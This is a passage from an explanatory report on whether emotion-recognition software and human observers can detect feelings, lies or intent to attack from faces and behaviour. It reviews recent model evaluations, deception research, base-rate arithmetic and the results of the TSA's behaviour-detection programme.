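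In the driving simulator, the researchers compared the video of each rider with the software's output and the comfort ratings to check whether the software had misread the riders' faces. They found that it had matched the visible expressions and missed no apparent reaction. Most of the faces hardly moved. The "happy" faces typically appeared after the pedestrian had crossed, perhaps out of relief. Of the nine riders who reacted at all, only one reacted as strongly when the same ride was repeated, although the comfort ratings were fairly consistent. The network is known to mistake fear for sadness or surprise, but it rarely returned those labels either.

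Voices and words are no more reliable as a guide to agitation. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained speech and text models on observers' labels for podcast clips, then tested them against speakers' ratings of themselves. For unscripted monologues, agreement (1 is perfect) was about 0.3 on whether the speaker felt good or bad and close to zero on whether the speaker felt calm or excited. Human observers did no better on calm versus excited, with an agreement of −0.04 between their ratings and the speakers' own. An officer looking for nervous passengers is mostly judging how calm or excited they are.

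*Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, about a computer tutoring system, compares expression software with students' own reports and skin conductance. The software agreed with the students' reports 75.6% of the time once the researchers grouped similar emotions. Agreement was 84% for happiness and 7% for surprise. Skin conductance agreed with the software 60% of the time and with the students 41%. Some newer collections of faces include physiological recordings, such as *MMME* (2025), which covers very brief expressions. But datasets of this kind usually merge muscle codes, the intended effect of the video clip and the volunteer's own report into a single label, so a model's score can't show which of the three the model tracks.

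### Larger models and the same labels

By 2026, general-purpose vision-language models could match or beat specialists at labelling still faces, but their scores depended heavily on how researchers posed the question. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, re-ran a benchmark of 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had each rated on 40 emotions. The benchmark's creators had concluded that such models were on average hardly better than guessing. But one of their prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to list 22 others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at chance under that prompt and 0.43 under another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

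Hallmen and colleagues instead asked eleven open models one yes-or-no question per emotion and measured the probability of "yes". On the five emotions that the experts agreed about most, two experts agreed with each other at 0.47, compared with only 0.20 across all 40 emotions. On those five, the models' agreement with an individual expert averaged 0.55, and every model agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did. This is a strong result for perceiving expressions, but the paper notes that the ratings record how observers perceive an expression, "not what anyone felt". The study could not test whether the models detect feelings, because image generators made all the portraits and no real people were shown.

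Video is harder for vision-language models. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, tested several, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on clips with equal numbers for each emotion. The general models did worse than classifiers built for emotion recognition, and did worst on rarer emotions such as contempt. Shuffling the frames barely changed their accuracy, which suggests that they treated each clip as an unordered set of still images. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and newer ones may have closed much of this gap. The specialised classifiers had trouble too. One scored 0.70 for happiness and 0.18 for contempt, where 1 is perfect.

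### Whose faces the software misreads

In 2018 Lauren Rhue audited commercial products using a small set of faces and only two race labels. Khan and Stinson's audit used seven race labels. They ran two of the best-performing networks, one trained on AffectNet and one on RAF-DB, on a collection of photographs from which observers had judged each person's race. From 2,650 results, they selected the people the networks had labelled with a negative emotion (anger, sadness, contempt or disgust) and looked at what their faces were doing.

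Of the negative labels given to faces that observers had labelled White, 23% went to smiling faces and 33% to neutral ones. The figures were 33% and 51% for Black faces, and 35% and 54% for Indian faces. Smiling and neutral faces together received more than four in five of the negative labels on Black faces and almost nine in ten of those on Indian faces. The difference from White faces was statistically significant for neutral faces in every group, but not for smiling faces labelled Latino or Middle Eastern.

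These figures are shares of the negative labels, so they do not give the chance that the software would assign a negative label to a smiling Black traveller, which an airport would need to know. But giving a smiling face a negative label is an error even by the software's own standard, since the smile is visible.

The training images are one likely cause of bias in emotion-recognition software. Only 4% of the images in Khan and Stinson's sample showed people with the darkest skin tones. *Biased Heritage* (2025) estimates that White faces dominate the AffectNet dataset, and that men and women are balanced overall but not within individual emotions, so a network can learn to associate an emotion with one sex. Newer designs are not necessarily fairer. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) found the largest differences between men and women in ViT and CLIP, two of the more modern designs it compared, while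 the older ResNet was among the least biased. Race was the largest source of disparity for every model, and age was generally the smallest.

More recent work suggests that age is a more serious problem. *Faces or Models?* (2026) compared five models on young, middle-aged and older faces, and all five became less accurate with each older group. Accuracy fell by between 11.7 and 15.2 percentage points from young to older faces, and the most accurate model went from 92.0% to 78.2%. In the three models trained on RAF-DB, the losses were largest for disgust, fear and anger, and the confidence scores also became less reliable with age, so a user would get less warning of a mistake. *Faces of Fairness* may disagree partly because it averaged several fairness measures rather than comparing accuracy directly.

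Evidence about culture is more limited for software than for human observers, and much of the recent work uses text. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tested how well models predict emotional responses in seven languages. On the text questions, GPT-4o scored 0.76 in English and 0.59 in Japanese, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.67 in English and 0.10 in Swahili. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) notes that earlier studies consistently found that language models' emotional interpretations were closest to those of Western, educated and rich societies. Neither result is about faces, but a system that relied on such a model to interpret a scene could inherit the bias.

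### What better software can and cannot fix

Most of the errors described so far are perception limits, meaning the software incorrectly registers what the face did. In the simulator, large eye-tracking glasses, bowed heads, skin tone and reflections from the monitor all interfered. Georgiou and colleagues add masks, blur and low resolution. Better cameras, more varied training pictures and larger models can reduce all of these errors, and on still portraits the best models already agree with experts as well as experts agree with one another.

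An information limit, by contrast, applies when the software has registered the face perfectly but the face still doesn't determine what the person feels. The airport queue from the previous section shows how the two interact. Of its 1,000 travellers, 100 are angry, 70 are scowling and 25 are both. If a program detects 80% of the scowls and wrongly reports a scowl on 2% of the other faces, it flags about 75 people, of whom 29% are angry. A perfect program flags the 70 people who are scowling, of whom 36% are angry, as worked out earlier. Better scowl detection can't raise that figure, and the program still misses the 75 angry travellers who aren't scowling.

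A neural network may pick up subtler signs than a scowl, but nobody knows how much information about feeling a face contains. So far, Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it contains some, but not very much.

Software can indicate when its emotion labels may be unreliable. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained five copies of a network on faces that had each been labelled by ten annotators. If each copy spreads its prediction across several emotions, the face is probably ambiguous, and more data won't help. If the copies' predictions differ, the picture is probably unlike anything in the training set. The system then gives a label, reports the ambiguity or withholds an answer. Its measure of ambiguity tracked disagreement among annotators fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66, but its measure of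 unfamiliarity was only moderately good at detecting badly degraded pictures. Because the system measures ambiguity among observers, it treats a smile that all ten annotators call happy as a clear case, whatever the person felt.

Context adds information that a sharper camera can't. El-Tawil and colleagues found that agreement with speakers' own reports of feeling good or bad rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the speakers were talking about something that mattered to them personally. Another language model judged how much it mattered, and the researchers only spot-checked its judgments. Some vision-language systems now process a whole scene. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to consider faces, body movements, surroundings and subtitles together. Before any improvements, Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 56% and 68% on four standard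 sets of clips, though these scores also measure agreement with labels.

In the simulator study, a model given only the context, in this case the car's movements, came within an accepted margin of the riders' comfort ratings 63% of the time. A model using only skin conductance did so 56% of the time, and one using both did so 65% of the time. Every rider took the same rides, so the model based on movements had mainly learned how people in general feel when a car brakes hard. Similarly, a system given only the news that a flight was cancelled could predict that its passengers would be annoyed, but it would need information about each person to tell which one was angrier than the rest.

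## Whether visible nervousness reveals lying or an intention to attack

An officer or camera that could tell exactly which travellers were afraid would help to find liars only if liars were noticeably more afraid than people who tell the truth. BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* describes a survey in which 70% of deception experts agreed that liars do not seem more nervous than truth-tellers. A large majority also agreed that looking away is no guide to lying. Most of the public assumes that liars are more afraid. According to Levine (2018), an American communication researcher, beliefs about how liars behave are shared across cultures, religions and languages, and people everywhere think that liars avoid eye contact.

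### Why a lie might show

The best-known theory was published by Ekman and Friesen in 1969. It concerns serious lies, with high stakes and strong emotions. A person telling such a lie has to hide both the feeling he is lying about and his guilt, anxiety or shame at lying. Ekman and Friesen thought that some of this emotion would escape as "leakage", mostly in the legs and feet and least in the face, because people have more reason and more ability to control their faces.

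Levine groups this with other "cue theories", all of which predict that lying changes behaviour in some specific way. Some hold that lying causes arousal, which should raise the pitch of the voice and make people fidget. Others hold that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so liars should make more speech errors.

The problem with all of them is that an honest person under suspicion may also be aroused and thinking hard about his answers, because he is afraid that nobody will believe him. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) found evidence of this by comparing experiments that gave speakers a special reason to be believed with experiments that did not. Observers who saw only silent video judged 54% of the speakers without such a reason to be truthful, but only 47% of those who had one. The motive made no difference to how truthful people sounded.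 Bond and DePaulo concluded that people who badly want to be believed look deceptive whether or not they are lying. Travellers questioned by a uniformed officer before a flight also badly want to be believed.

They also doubt that serious liars suffer as much as the theory requires. They argue that high stakes make a lie easier to justify to oneself, so the torment people expect to see is mostly imagined by observers. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it would explain why the expected signs are so hard to find.

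### Eye contact, fidgeting and other cues

*Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combines 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible cues relate to lying. In a typical experiment, students lie or tell the truth on instruction while researchers record how they speak and move. Many behaviours had little or no discernible link to lying. Liars were somewhat tenser on average, with higher voices and wider pupils, and they told less compelling stories.

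*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compares these results with figures on the behaviours that lead observers to think someone is lying. The table gives both as correlations. A positive number means people show more of the behaviour when they are lying (or are judged to be lying), a negative number means they show less of it, and 0 means no link.

| Behaviour | Link with being judged a liar | Link with actually lying |
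|---|---|---|
| Seeming nervous | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Making eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Looking away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Blinking | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Shifting posture | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Moving the arms | 0.37 | −0.19 |
| Moving the legs or feet | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| High-pitched voice | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Giving many details | −0.37 | −0.20 |

The zero correlation for eye contact comes from 32 studies with almost 1,500 people, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Nervousness is a slightly better cue. If half of a group are lying and nervousness follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.12 means that about 55% of the liars and 45% of the truth-tellers look more nervous than average. The most useful cue in the table is the number of details in a person's story, which an officer can't assess in someone who hasn't spoken.

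Observers also get the direction of some cues wrong. They suspect people who move their arms a lot, but in three studies with only 52 people in total, liars moved their arms less. A 2007 meta-analysis that GAO reviewed also found that, contrary to general belief, people move their hands, feet and legs less when they lie. The larger samples in Hartwig and Bond's table suggest that the effect is small. A liar may keep still because he is concentrating, or because he believes that liars fidget and is trying not to look like one. The SPOT score sheet penalised travellers for both fidgeting and a rigid posture.

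DePaulo and colleagues found that cues to deception were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed, especially when their self-image was at stake. This gives some support to defenders of these cues, who object that students telling harmless lies have nothing to fear. But Bond and DePaulo's comparison suggests that honest people who want to be believed change their behaviour too. Aldert Vrij, Maria Hartwig and Pär Anders Granhag reviewed the field again in 2019 and still called the relationship between nonverbal cues and deception "faint and unreliable".

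### How often people are right

Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without special aids or training, whether others were lying. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They accepted 61% of the true statements but recognised only 47% of the lies.

The judges were right 54% of the time with sound and picture, 53% with sound alone, and 50.5% with silent video. An officer watching a queue from a few metres away is much closer to the silent-video condition than to the others.

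In 19 studies, police officers, judges, customs officials and other professionals who encounter lies at work judged the same statements as ordinary volunteers, and the two groups were equally accurate. Across the wider set of studies, the professionals were more likely to call someone a liar.

Judges' accuracy rose from 52% to 56% when they had seen the same person before. TSA's baseline described a whole checkpoint rather than an individual traveller, so its officers could expect little of this benefit.

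Some experiments have reported accuracy of around 70% in detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo think these results are mostly luck, because the high scores come from small tests and the results of larger tests cluster close to the average. They also reject the complaint that researchers have studied only trivial lies. By 2006 researchers had studied murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies told during criminal interrogations, and accuracy was still within a few points of 50%.

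A better objection is that exactly half the statements were lies in 343 of the 384 groups of judges, a mix very different from that in an airport queue. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the same data with this in mind. Judges tend to believe what they hear, so their overall accuracy rises when most statements are true, even though they are no better at spotting the lies. The experiments also forced people to decide on the spot. Outside the laboratory, people who describe how they discovered a lie usually say that it took days or longer and involved physical evidence or a third party.

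Why the judges do so badly matters for anyone planning to train them. Perhaps they rely on the wrong signs, in which case a course could teach them the right ones. Or perhaps the right ones hardly exist. Hartwig and Bond separated these explanations with a formula that the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work inspired. Expressed as a correlation, the accuracy of lie judgements is 0.21, which they divide into three factors:

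0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.36 measures how well a combination of behaviours predicts lying. The 0.63 measures how well the same behaviours predict people's judgements, and the 0.93 measures how closely the cues people use match the ones that work. That match is already good, though it is somewhat lower, perhaps 0.73 to 0.86, if Hartwig and Bond relax one of their assumptions. Accuracy is limited because the behaviours predict lying only weakly. In other kinds of human judgement, the figure corresponding to the 0.36 averages 0.80.

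An ideal judge, who used every cue with perfect consistency, would raise the last two factors to 1 and reach 0.36. That is about 65% correct when there are equal numbers of lies and truths. Better training could therefore help a little, but it could not make these cues a dependable test. The 65% figure also applies only to a judge who can hear what people say.

### Microexpressions

A more specific version of Ekman's theory, which became popular with police and security trainers, holds that a suppressed emotion can appear briefly on the face before the person hides it. These microexpressions last less than half a second, usually between a twenty-fifth and a fifteenth of a second.

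Microexpressions are rare. In 2008 the psychologists Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke examined 697 facial expressions, frame by frame, from volunteers who were showing, faking or hiding their reactions to emotional pictures. They found 14 microexpressions, none of which involved the whole face. Six of the 14 came from people who were not faking anything. A screener who relied on microexpressions would miss nearly every deceptive face and still stop some honest people.

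Microexpressions are also hard to recognise live. RAND, a US research organisation, accepted in a 2013 report that frame-by-frame coding of video can link microexpressions to deception. But the coding takes hours, and RAND concluded that people could not do it in real time at a checkpoint. Training courses are meant to teach people to spot microexpressions faster by eye. In 2019 Sarah Jordan, Maria Hartwig and colleagues gave some of 90 volunteers a well-known microexpression course, others a bogus course and the rest no training. All of them then judged whether people in five videos were lying. The trained group did no better than the others, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance. Ninety people are too few to rule out a small benefit, but a course that security agencies pay for should produce a large one.

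However, David Matsumoto and Hyisung Hwang reported in 2018 that microexpressions distinguished truths from lies about future malicious intent, which is what airport screeners try to detect. But their subjects were volunteers who followed a script and did not intend any harm.

### Software trained to find liars

Software can examine every frame without tiring, so it might find patterns that people miss. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (Suen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a neural network did far better than professional interviewers. The subjects were 121 people applying for real jobs at a Taiwanese company. Each applicant, alone, recorded answers to five questions on a phone or similar device. For one question, they had to describe explaining a complicated task to someone.

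Afterwards, the applicants filled in a questionnaire for the researchers, who promised not to share it with the employer. On it, the applicants rated from 1 to 5 how far they had promoted themselves honestly and how far they had invented or hidden things. The network learned to predict these scores from facial and head movements alone. On the test clips, its predictions accounted for 79% to 92% of the variation in the applicants' scores.

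The questionnaire was the only measure of lying, since nobody checked the applicants' stories. Suen and colleagues argue reasonably that only the applicant knows how much he exaggerated, but a person who lies to an employer may also lie to a researcher or to himself. Each score also covers a whole interview, so the network never learned to pick out a particular lie. Applicants whom another program had rated as more neurotic and less extraverted tended to admit making up more, so a network could predict the scores fairly well by recognising an anxious manner, without detecting deception.

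The test method probably inflated those first figures too. The researchers cut each 15-minute recording into 11 five-minute clips, each overlapping the next by four minutes, and randomly divided the resulting 1,331 clips into training and test sets. They do not report whether they kept all of one person's clips in the same set. If they did not, almost every test clip shared most of its footage with a training clip, and the network needed only to match the face to a score from training.

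A separate test on 30 new applicants avoids this problem, and its results were correspondingly lower. The correlation between the network's estimates and the applicants' own scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the behaviour, so the network accounted for roughly 28% to 52% of the variation. The human interviewers did much worse, with correlations from −0.26 to 0.15, but they barely agreed with one another, which makes them a weak comparison. With only 30 applicants, a measured correlation of 0.53 is also compatible with a true value as low as 0.2.

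The network beat the interviewers on people who were not in its training data, which many systems of this kind have not been shown to do. But these 30 people were applying to the same company through the same video platform as the original applicants. A stricter check would be a cross-dataset test, in which researchers train a program on one collection of recordings and run it on another with different people, cameras and reasons to lie. Suen and colleagues did not run one. They caution that their findings may not apply to other cultures or to less competitive job markets, and they recommend using the software's output to choose follow-up questions, not to reach a verdict. The study provides no evidence that the network would work on a stranger walking through a terminal, who has answered no questions and whose face is on camera for a few seconds.

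### From a lie to a plan

An intention to attack is harder to study than lying because researchers can't create a real one in volunteers. A volunteer who is told to lie does lie, but one who is told to intend a bombing only pretends to.

Three expert reviews have considered whether observers can nevertheless detect such intentions. According to GAO, the JASON panel found no compelling evidence that human observers in the field can detect the physiological signals of fear or nervousness from a distance. The panel also criticised how programmes explained their successes. For example, officers might stop a man who is behaving oddly, discover that he is wanted for burglary, and only then attribute his behaviour to guilt, without having set any criterion for this beforehand. He may have been behaving oddly because he had lost his passport. Even a real correlation between odd behaviour and guilt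 would not show that one caused the other.

RAND was more hopeful in a 2013 report. It accepted that behavioural science has linked some nonverbal behaviours to emotional and psychological states, but found that differences between individuals limit how useful these behaviours are for spotting an attack in advance. It judged that the methods for measuring their potential were poorly developed and worth further study. It also thought that software combining body movement, vocal stress and microexpressions might eventually work, though the technology was at an early stage.

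In a 2008 report on privacy and counterterrorism, a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, wrote that the evidence linking bodily signs to mental states weakens as those states become more complicated. The evidence was strongest for simple states such as arousal, weak for deception, and close to nonexistent for terrorist intent. The committee could not agree that any technique for monitoring behaviour or physiology was ready for any use against terrorism.

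These reviews are more than a decade old, and Matsumoto and Hwang's experiment is the kind of work RAND wanted to see. Overturning the committee's ranking would take much more work of this kind, with real stakes and independent replication. Suen and colleagues' result does not overturn it, because it concerns what applicants said about their past.

Questioning people is more promising than watching them. GAO cites several studies from 2012 and 2013 in which interviewers asked unexpected questions, and it notes that the airport programme did not use this technique. This fits older findings. Bond and DePaulo found that unprepared lies are somewhat easier to detect than prepared ones, and Hartwig and Bond concluded that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would help more than teaching observers better cues. A traveller with a cover story has probably rehearsed the purpose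 of his trip but may not have rehearsed how he will get from the airport to his hotel, and an officer can check that answer. The method detects false stories rather than planned attacks, so it would also catch travellers who lie for unrelated reasons.

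## Why most alarms are false when attackers are rare

Even if some signs did separate attackers from other travellers, and officers read them far better than observers did in the deception experiments, most of the people officers stopped would still be harmless, because almost nobody who walks through an airport is planning an attack.

### What a flag is worth

The positive predictive value of a flag is the share of flagged people who are attackers. The number of attackers flagged depends on the test's sensitivity and how many attackers there are. The number of harmless people flagged depends on the test's specificity and how many harmless people there are, which at an airport is nearly everyone.

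Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts this in one line. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derives it for medical screening:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Take an invented airport with one million passengers, 10 of them attackers, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

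| | Attackers | Harmless passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 899,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |

Of the 100,007 people flagged, 8 are attackers, so about one flag in 12,500 is right. A flag is still informative, because a passenger picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an attacker, and a flag makes that about eight times as likely. This factor of eight is the likelihood ratio, the 80% of attackers who set off the test divided by the 10% of harmless people who do. It measures how much a flag should shift the odds that someone is an attacker, however common attackers are in the crowd.

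*The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), a critique of the European border project iBorderCtrl, applies this calculation to a lie detector that flagged 73.66% of liars and 24.45% of truthful people, a likelihood ratio of about three. If one traveller in 20 is lying, as in the paper's figures, only about 14% of the people flagged are liars. Attackers are far rarer than liars, so with the same error rates an even smaller share of the people flagged would be attackers.

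The base rate also explains why a test can work reasonably well on police suspects but be nearly useless for screening people in a queue. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a test that catches half of all deceptive people. If half of the criminal suspects tested are guilty, 81% of those who fail are deceptive. If one in 1,000 employees tested is a security risk, the figure is 0.4%. The report found that the base rate made more difference than either the test's accuracy or how strictly examiners applied it.

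### One hostile vehicle in a thousand

With a more accurate test, a larger share of alarms are real, but most can still be false. At a hypothetical military checkpoint, 1,000 vehicles pass each day, one of them is hostile, and the soldiers' test correctly classifies 95% of hostile vehicles and 95% of harmless ones. Over 20 days, the soldiers flag 19 of the 20 hostile vehicles and 999 of the 19,980 harmless ones, so under 2% of the flagged vehicles are hostile.

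Catching the twentieth hostile vehicle would hardly change the percentage of flags that are correct. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more. For nine flags in ten to be correct, a test could raise only about two false alarms alongside its 19 correct flags, or one for every 9,500 harmless vehicles. The test in the example raises one for every 20. Showing that a system's false alarm rate is as low as one in 9,500 would take tens of thousands of trials.

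Requiring several signs at once makes false alarms rarer, which was TSA's defence of its score sheet. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that such a system can still flag many innocent people. Suppose a system checks everyone for 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person matches 0.5% of the time, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance of an innocent person matching 15 indicators named in advance is around one in 30 decillion (a decillion is a 1 followed by 33 zeros). But the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and there are enormously many such combinations. In a city of a million innocent people it would flag about 226, or one in 4,400, which is still twice the rate that the checkpoint could tolerate.

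Pollanen calls a system unreliable once it is almost certain to flag at least one innocent person. That is a stricter standard than a security agency would adopt, since a city could tolerate 226 unnecessary interviews. However, the calculation assumes that the indicators are independent. When they are correlated, as TSA's clusters of signs probably are, more innocent people reach the threshold.

A points system also magnifies differences between groups. In another of Pollanen's examples, three matches out of 100 indicators trigger an alert, and people in one neighbourhood are four times as likely as people in another to match any given indicator by chance. The first neighbourhood's residents receive about 23 times as many false alerts. By the same arithmetic, travellers who sweat easily and were brought up to look away from officials would make up far more than their share of the people searched.

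### Moving the threshold

Most tests produce a score, and someone must choose the score that triggers action. If TSA had lowered its threshold for searching passengers from four points to three, officers would have searched more innocent people who were nervous and also more attackers (if attackers scored higher than other people at all). With a given test, missing fewer attackers means accepting more false alarms. A more accurate test can reduce both missed attackers and false alarms.

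The National Research Council's *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing* quantifies the trade-off. The table applies its figures to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The accuracy index runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. The committee thought polygraphs were highly unlikely to reach 0.90 in real screening.

| Spies caught, out of 10 | Loyal employees who fail, accuracy 0.90 | Loyal employees who fail, accuracy 0.80 |
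|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,664 | 3,616 |
| 5 | 350 | 1,160 |
| 2 | 40 | 208 |

Even with the better test and the threshold that flags the fewest people, 40 of the 42 employees who fail are loyal, and eight spies pass. The committee worried about the spies who pass because it found a widespread belief among security officials that passing a polygraph clears a person of suspicion. It thought a lenient threshold was still likely to deter some spies from applying, but was struck by how little evidence there was about deterrence.

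A sensible threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The National Research Council's rule for classifying people amounts to flagging someone when the odds that he is a threat exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. At the invented airport, the odds after a flag are about 1 to 12,500. A search is therefore worth making if missing an attacker is more than 12,500 times as bad as searching a harmless passenger, which is surely true when the miss means a bomb on a full aircraft and the search is a pat-down.

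### The case for a cheap second look

So a low positive predictive value does not by itself discredit a screening test, and the best defence of behaviour detection starts from this point. Officers use the flag only to choose whom to check more closely, and that check separates the few attackers from everyone else. At TSA's average of 13 minutes each, checking everyone flagged at the invented airport would take about 21,700 hours, a modest amount of time for stopping eight attackers. If officers picked the same number of passengers at random, they would check only one attacker.

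The defence holds if the flag picks out attackers at a higher rate than other people and the closer look works. The figures of 80% and 90% were invented, and they were generous. In the deception experiments, about 55% of liars looked more nervous than average, against 45% of truth-tellers. If attackers stood out no more than those liars did, officers who stopped everyone above that average would search about 450,000 people, including five or six of the 10 attackers. A random search of the same number of people would include four or five.

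The closer look can also fail, because people get worse at finding things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the cases contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that searchers who rarely find anything become less willing to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also appears in TSA officers and is hard to reduce. These studies tested visual search, and patting down a passenger may be different, but an officer at the invented airport would search about 12,500 people for each attacker.

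### Two tests that make the same mistake

Repeating a test helps a great deal if the errors are independent, meaning that a harmless person who fails the first test is no more likely than any other harmless person to fail the second. A second test as accurate as the first would then clear nine in ten of the 99,999 harmless passengers who failed the first. About 10,000 of them would remain, along with six or seven attackers, so roughly one in 1,560 flagged people would be an attacker. Each extra test also misses some attackers. More than nine in ten flagged people would be attackers only after seven positive results in a row, and by then about eight of the original 10 attackers would have been cleared.

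Independent test results are hard to get. Balayla warns that repeating a test on the same person soon afterwards, under the same conditions, may not count as a new observation, and recommends using a different test where one exists. Research on diagnosing animal diseases has found the same problem, and *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* notes that tests built on similar principles tend to make the same errors.

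A second test for nervousness adds little, because it tends to flag the same harmless people as the first. A woman who is afraid of flying sweats in front of the first officer, and she will still be sweating when she reaches the second, or when a camera measures her pulse. If the second test flags 90% of the harmless passengers who failed the first, and 95% of the attackers who did, about 90,000 harmless people remain under suspicion. About one flag in 11,800 is then correct, barely better than the one in 12,500 after the first test. Telling the second officer the first one's verdict makes matters worse. The National Research Council's committee pointed out that examiners who see earlier verdicts will agree with one another more often, but their final decision will probably be less accurate.

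The errors also repeat from one trip to the next. *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a mathematical result by William Press about profiling by ethnicity or nationality. Screening people at least in proportion to their estimated risk is no more efficient than choosing them at random, even if the estimates are perfect, because officers waste effort repeatedly screening the same innocent people. A nervous frequent flyer would likewise be screened repeatedly unless the system recorded that officers had already cleared him.

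A search for a weapon is a much better second test, because fear of flying does not make a passenger more likely to carry one. But airports already scan passengers and their luggage, so the flag adds protection only where a closer search would find something that the routine scan misses. The first test's sensitivity does not measure how often that happens.

### When the response is lethal

At the checkpoint, 53 harmless vehicles set off the test for every hostile one. Shooting at every flagged vehicle would make sense only if letting one attacker through were more than 53 times as bad as shooting the people in a harmless car. A weak test is tolerable at a search table because missing an attacker is far worse than searching a harmless person, but at the checkpoint either error can kill.

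US troops learn to shout, shine a light and show a weapon before they fire, and each step further tests whether the driver is a threat. But the errors in these tests are far from independent. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, lists drivers who failed to stop because their brakes were faulty, their glasses were at home or the radio drowned out the warning shots. A driver with bad brakes will fail every test that requires him to stop. An Army lawyer told the clinic that if a car keeps speeding, "the interpretation is that they've seen my shot", and that the driver is breaking the rules on purpose. Soldiers who reason this way count each ignored warning as new evidence of a threat, when one harmless cause may explain them all.

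Talking Points Memo's *We've Shot 'An Amazing Number Of People' Who Were Not Threats* quotes General Stanley McChrystal, then the commander in Afghanistan, as saying that he knew of no case in more than nine months in which troops had hurt someone and the vehicle turned out to contain a bomb or weapons. In Iraq, some of the people killed in similar incidents were insurgents. Channel 4 (2010) reported that US military logs for 2004 to 2009 recorded 834 deaths, 681 of them civilians. Truthout's *Iraq hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* puts the number of insurgents killed at 120, out of 13,963 incidents, most of which ended without harm. By the US military's records, about one in seven people killed was an insurgent. The soldiers were judging how people drove, which is probably better evidence of a threat than how nervous they looked.

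### Attackers who know the signs

All these calculations use a fixed sensitivity, but attackers can learn what officers look for. The SPOT score sheet has been public since 2015, and anyone can watch a checkpoint. An attacker who knows the signs has a strong reason to avoid showing them, and an organisation can choose people who don't show them anyway. Harmless passengers have no reason to hide the signs and will go on fidgeting, so the false alarms continue while the sensitivity falls.

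If the sensitivity of the airport test dropped from 80% to 40%, one flag in 25,000 would be correct. At 10%, the test would flag attackers exactly as often as everyone else, so a flag would carry no information. Below 10%, the people officers waved through would be slightly more likely to be attackers than the people they searched. Airport staff would have trouble noticing any of this, because the number of flags would barely change and attackers who pass the test do not report it.

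Attackers adapt to scanners too, but someone who wants to blow up an aircraft has to carry a bomb and does not have to look frightened. Making security less predictable partly addresses the problem of adaptation. *Increasing the deterrence of airport security checks by managing expectations through communication* describes software at Los Angeles airport that randomises checkpoints and patrol routes, so observers have less of a pattern to exploit. At the invented airport, random searches of one passenger in ten would reach, on average, one of the 10 attackers, however well they had studied the signs.

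## Results of behaviour detection at airports

TSA spent about $900 million on SPOT between 2007 and 2012, nearly four-fifths of it on staff. GAO reviewed the programme in 2010, 2013 and 2017, and its reports contain most of the public information about the results. TSA had tried SPOT at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, only to see whether airports could run it. It then sent officers to airports across the country without checking whether they could find dangerous people.

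By 2011 SPOT officers were scoring passengers on 94 signs, and the scores determined whom they searched and when they called the police. TSA's planners assumed that an officer could properly assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds, but TSA collected no data that could confirm this. Ekman, whose research TSA had cited in support of SPOT, watched the officers at work and said that researchers needed to find out how long people can observe so intensely before they tire.

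### Arrests and misses

The table shows what happened to passengers whom officers pulled aside in two periods. The later period covers the US fiscal years 2011 and 2012 (October 2010 to September 2012) at 49 of the airports that TSA thought most at risk of attack.

| | May 2004 to August 2008, all SPOT airports | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers pulled aside for a search | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
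| Passed to the police | 14,104 (9%) | about 8,700 (14%) |
| Arrested | 1,083 (0.7%) | 365 (0.6%) |

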